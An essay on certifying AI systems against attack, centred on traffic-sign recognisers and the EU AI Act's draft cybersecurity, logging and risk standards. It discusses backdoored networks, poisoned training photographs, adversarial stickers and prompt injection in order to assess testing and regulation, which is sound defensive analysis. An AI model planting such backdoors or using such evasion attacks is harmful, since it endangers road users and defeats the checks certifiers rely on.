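An assessor who has the full record of a network's training, the results of attacks on it and perhaps some explanations of its decisions must still decide whether this is good enough. In 2020 Berghoff and colleagues left that question open. They thought it conceivable that certification and defences would only ever give probabilistic guarantees. In that case, they wrote, people need to discuss how much residual risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI over older technology, and how to test whether a system stays within that level. They considered banning systems that cannot guarantee this from particularly safety-critical uses.

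### The driving test

Their model for such a test is the driving test. It enforces a certain standard, though passing it does not guarantee that a driver will always obey the rules or never hurt anyone. An AI system might have to pass a similar test to get regulatory approval. Its users would then learn the risks, the benefits and the conditions under which the assessment holds.

The comparison is a useful reminder that the public already shares the road with drivers whom nobody has proved safe. But a driving examiner relies on much more than the test. If a learner stops at all 20 stop signs on the route, this rules out only an error rate above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The examiner can still be fairly confident in the learner, because a person who stops at 20 ordinary signs will also stop at one with a yellow sticky note on it. The backdoored networks that Gu and colleagues trained show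 that this inference fails for a neural network.

A learner driver also doesn't face an attacker who studies them for months to find a pattern that makes them speed through a junction. Even if someone found such a pattern, it would work on only that driver, while a pattern that fools a network could work on thousands of cars that run it.

One possible standard is that an AI system should do better than people. In their 2021 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues suggest discussing this standard for cases where nobody can guarantee correct operation. They would measure risk as the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability, and they want the comparison to hold under attack too. They add that good average performance can hide much worse performance for some groups, as with skin-cancer detection for black patients.

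Suppose a fleet of cars passes 10 million stop signs a day. Human drivers would miss 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, while the recogniser misses 1 in 100,000, or 100 a day, so it prevents 900 misses a day. If someone attaches a sticker that fools the recogniser to a single sign that 900 of the cars pass every day, the extra misses cancel that benefit. An attacker would probably choose a junction where a miss is more dangerous than usual, so the total risk would be higher than with human drivers for the same number of misses.

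Engineers who build brakes or railway signals already work with numerical limits called safety integrity levels. The strictest level in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a car maker would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night. The result would apply only to the traffic the cars had met, and wouldn't cover a sticker that someone later designed to fool the system.

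### An approval for one version

A driving licence can last for decades because a driver's abilities usually change slowly. A car maker can replace a neural network overnight, and test results for the old network are weak evidence about the new one. If it takes 30,000 tests to show that a network's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a maker who updates the network every month needs 360,000 tests a year to show this for every version.

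European law regulates changes to a system through the concept of substantial modification. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The exemption for planned changes is practical, since few companies could go through a full approval after every retraining. But it also creates a security risk, because a planned retraining on new photographs gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned ones.

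A certifier could approve the update procedure as well as the network. The maker would run a fixed set of attacks on every new version, compare it class by class with the previous version, and record a hash of its weights. Outsiders would design new attacks at longer intervals. The hash would at least show which network the approval covers.

### How the AI Act divides the matter

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include those that decide about jobs or loans and those that serve as safety components in certain products. It distributes the properties from the BSI paper over several articles. Article 11 deals with technical documentation, and adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the subjects of the other four in a blog post on one of the standards:

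| Article | Subject | Nearest property in the BSI paper |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation | Documentation |
| 12 | Record-keeping and logging | Documentation |
| 13 | Transparency and information for users | Interpretability, in part |
| 14 | Human oversight | Interpretability, in part |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Integrity and robustness |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure. It also separates the two meanings of robustness, covering errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness and resistance to attackers under cybersecurity. This is close to the view that keeps three security goals, because it treats an attacker's sticker on a stop sign as a security matter, but not snow on the sign.

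Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. This is a form of interpretability, but its purpose is sensible use. A bank clerk may understand what a credit score means without being able to tell whether somebody has tampered with the model.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The amendments also simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones, according to the Future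 of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI systems covered by the law on vehicle approval, which the Act lists in a separate part of Annex I. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. Article 15 therefore indicates what future vehicle rules may require of a traffic-sign recogniser.

### Who fills in "appropriate"

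The details come from harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards in a joint committee. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

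By 21 October 2026 only one of the standards was ready. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company can follow the standard carefully and still sell a network that a sticker fools, because good procedures make testing more likely but don't set how well the network must perform.

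To save time, CEN and CENELEC let the committee skip the final vote on a standard if national members approve the draft at the earlier enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version. A standard may therefore be published with a weak test even if someone pointed out the weakness during the enquiry.

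How much risk the public should bear is partly a political question, but few members of the public can follow how the committee answers it. The committee's unfinished projects are confidential, and the German standards body DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft on cybersecurity. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

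### The draft standard on cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, draft of May 2026) supports the part of Article 15 that deals with attackers. It covers five classes of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each class it provides measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the threat. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk, a narrower meaning than in most writing on security.

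For poisoned photographs of stop signs, a car maker might apply the five like this:

1. Prevent: accept photographs only from known sources, and sign them on arrival.
2. Detect: look for odd groups in the network's activations.
3. Respond: withdraw the suspect network and go back to an older one.
4. Resolve: remove the poisoned photographs and train again.
5. Control: check each reading against a map, so that a wrong one does less harm.

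The map is a defence outside the model, so the draft at least partly accommodates engineers who want to put security there, but it leaves ordinary server and network security to other standards.

The draft's basic definitions follow the three-goal view. It defines a cybersecurity incident as something that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability. It takes its definition of integrity, the "property of accuracy and completeness", from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. Unlike the U.S. Code's definition, this one is broad enough to cover evasion, because a stop sign that the network reads as a speed limit is inaccurate information.

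The draft's definition of an adversarial example could also cause trouble in testing. It describes an input with a "small perturbation" compared to a typical one, which might lead a tester to try only faint pixel changes. A yellow note on a sign is small only in the sense that it covers little of the picture. The note clearly fits the draft's broader definition of evasion, an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so a tester who starts from that definition would also try sticky notes.

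Interpretability does not appear in the draft's introduction or in its clause and annex headings. Documentation has a full clause, covering the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. The headings suggest that these are mostly accounts in the provider's own words. An assessor can check a test report by repeating the test, but a list of threats shows only the threats the provider thought of.

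The clause on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It has a heading for what testers assume the attacker knows, and test results mean little without that information. The drafters evidently saw that one test is not enough, since another heading covers when testing is due during a system's life.

The draft's acceptance criteria take up less than a page. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. In the introduction, though, the right level depends on the system's purpose, data, scale and surroundings. The introduction offers no guarantee against all attacks, and it allows a provider to use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation.

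This approach would be hard to combine with a single pass mark for every system, and a text of less than a page has no room for a long table of different marks. In practice, a certifier would probably have to judge whether the provider's own limits are reasonable. The documentation would then need to include the provider's justification for those limits as well as the evidence.

The draft covers language models only briefly. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its subsection on generative AI is only about a page long and has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. A certifier assessing an assistant that reads e-mail and can send money would find more help in the work on limiting permissions.

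DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the German enquiry closed on 15 July 2026. By late October the draft had still not become a harmonised standard. Until it does, a company can use it as a guide, but following it gives no presumption of compliance.

### The drafts on logging, robustness and risk

A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers logging and comes closer to setting levels. It requires a provider to decide how traceable a system must be based on the kind of harm the system could do. If the harm could be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. This sets a minimum retention period without picking an arbitrary number of months.

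The draft also describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, well enough for an authority to verify that it matched the version placed on the market. If a car misreads a sign, investigators could then check whether it was running the approved network. To find out whether that network already had a backdoor when the certifier approved it, they would need the training records, because the logs would not show this.

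In February 2026, a single draft covered both accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed that draft's number under transparency. DIN's catalogue still shows the old title above a summary that describes transparency. New projects for accuracy and for robustness began on 4 August, and the catalogue lists the robustness project as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but companies will eventually have to consult three documents. The work on accuracy and robustness is behind the work on cybersecurity.

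ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning systems, came out in 2025. None of the major European standards on the Luxembourg list, finished or planned, has either word in its title. BSI's 2025 white paper raises doubts about explanation methods in assessments, which are a good reason to leave it that way.

The cybersecurity draft leaves acceptable risk to another draft, on risk management. It does not set up its own risk-management system, and its results feed into the overall one. According to ETUC, the risk-management draft sets out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". People in Germany could comment on it until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). These European methods are still in draft six years after the BSI authors raised the question of residual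 risk.

### Two older catalogues

In 2021, BSI published its own criteria for AI services that companies rent over the internet, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue* (AIC4). The criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. An independent auditor checks whether the provider meets them and writes a report for customers.

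AIC4 is the closest audit equivalent to the BSI authors' view, since its catalogue covers robustness, explainability and data handling together. But it leaves the provider to work out how much explainability a service needs. Two services can meet the same criterion at very different levels, so a customer has to read the audit report and not just check that one exists.

ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, takes a more traditional approach in EN 304 223, its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, which cover a system from design to disposal. Developers have to document their data, models and prompts, and publish hashes of the model components they pass on so that recipients can check their integrity. The standard treats interpretability as a support for human oversight, and mentions explainable outputs as one way to help the people who supervise a system.

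A requirement to publish a hash is easier to apply than most of the others, because the certifier can check in seconds whether a provider has met it and nobody needs to argue about what level is appropriate.

### Auditors before standards in the United States

American rules focus on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

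A federal arrangement is due to start sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure against.

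Requiring an audit does not set a level either. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety rules, a company with modest rules can pass easily. The findings about model cards and the transparency index also suggest that auditors may measure how complete the paperwork is because that is easiest to measure. But an auditor with access to the company's systems can also run checks that a reader of model cards cannot, such as repeating a training interval or checking a hash.

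### What has become a duty

The European texts and the BSI catalogue differ most over interpretability:

| Text | Robustness against attackers | Documentation | Interpretability | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Part of cybersecurity | Separate duties | Help for users in interpreting outputs | Three goals |
| Cybersecurity draft | Tests and acceptance criteria | Full clause | No clause | Three goals, with some outside barriers |
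| Logging draft | Outside its subject | Logs, with levels set by harm | No clause | Three goals, with logs as support |
| AIC4 | Criteria | Criteria, mainly for data | Criteria | BSI authors |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing | Written records and hashes | An aid to human oversight | Three goals, with some outside barriers |

The American audit duties belong to none of the three positions, since they settle who checks a company and leave open which properties matter.

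Of the three properties, documentation is the furthest along as a legal requirement. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, with some exceptions for open models, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The most capable of these models must also have adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity. Robustness against attackers will become mandatory for high-risk systems in December 2027 at the earliest. No text in the table requires a company to make a network's internal workings understandable so that an inspector can look for tampering.

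Part of the reason is probably that a regulator can see at once whether a document exists, whereas robustness has to be tested and interpretability has no agreed measure. Documentation is therefore easy to enforce, but it may not be the best protection.

A certifier who has to decide before the standards are ready could still set minimum levels. The documentation requirements can be strict: a hash and a recorded source for every training file, and a random selection of training intervals that the certifier can reproduce. For robustness, the certifier could specify an attacker and an amount of effort. A maker of sign recognisers might have to show that outside experts with full access to the network could not find a sticker that makes it misread a sign in, say, three months, or longer if a misread sign could do more harm. No level of interpretability is worth requiring yet. A certifier can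 use the maker's explanations to choose what to test, but should give no credit for an explanation that only looks reassuring.
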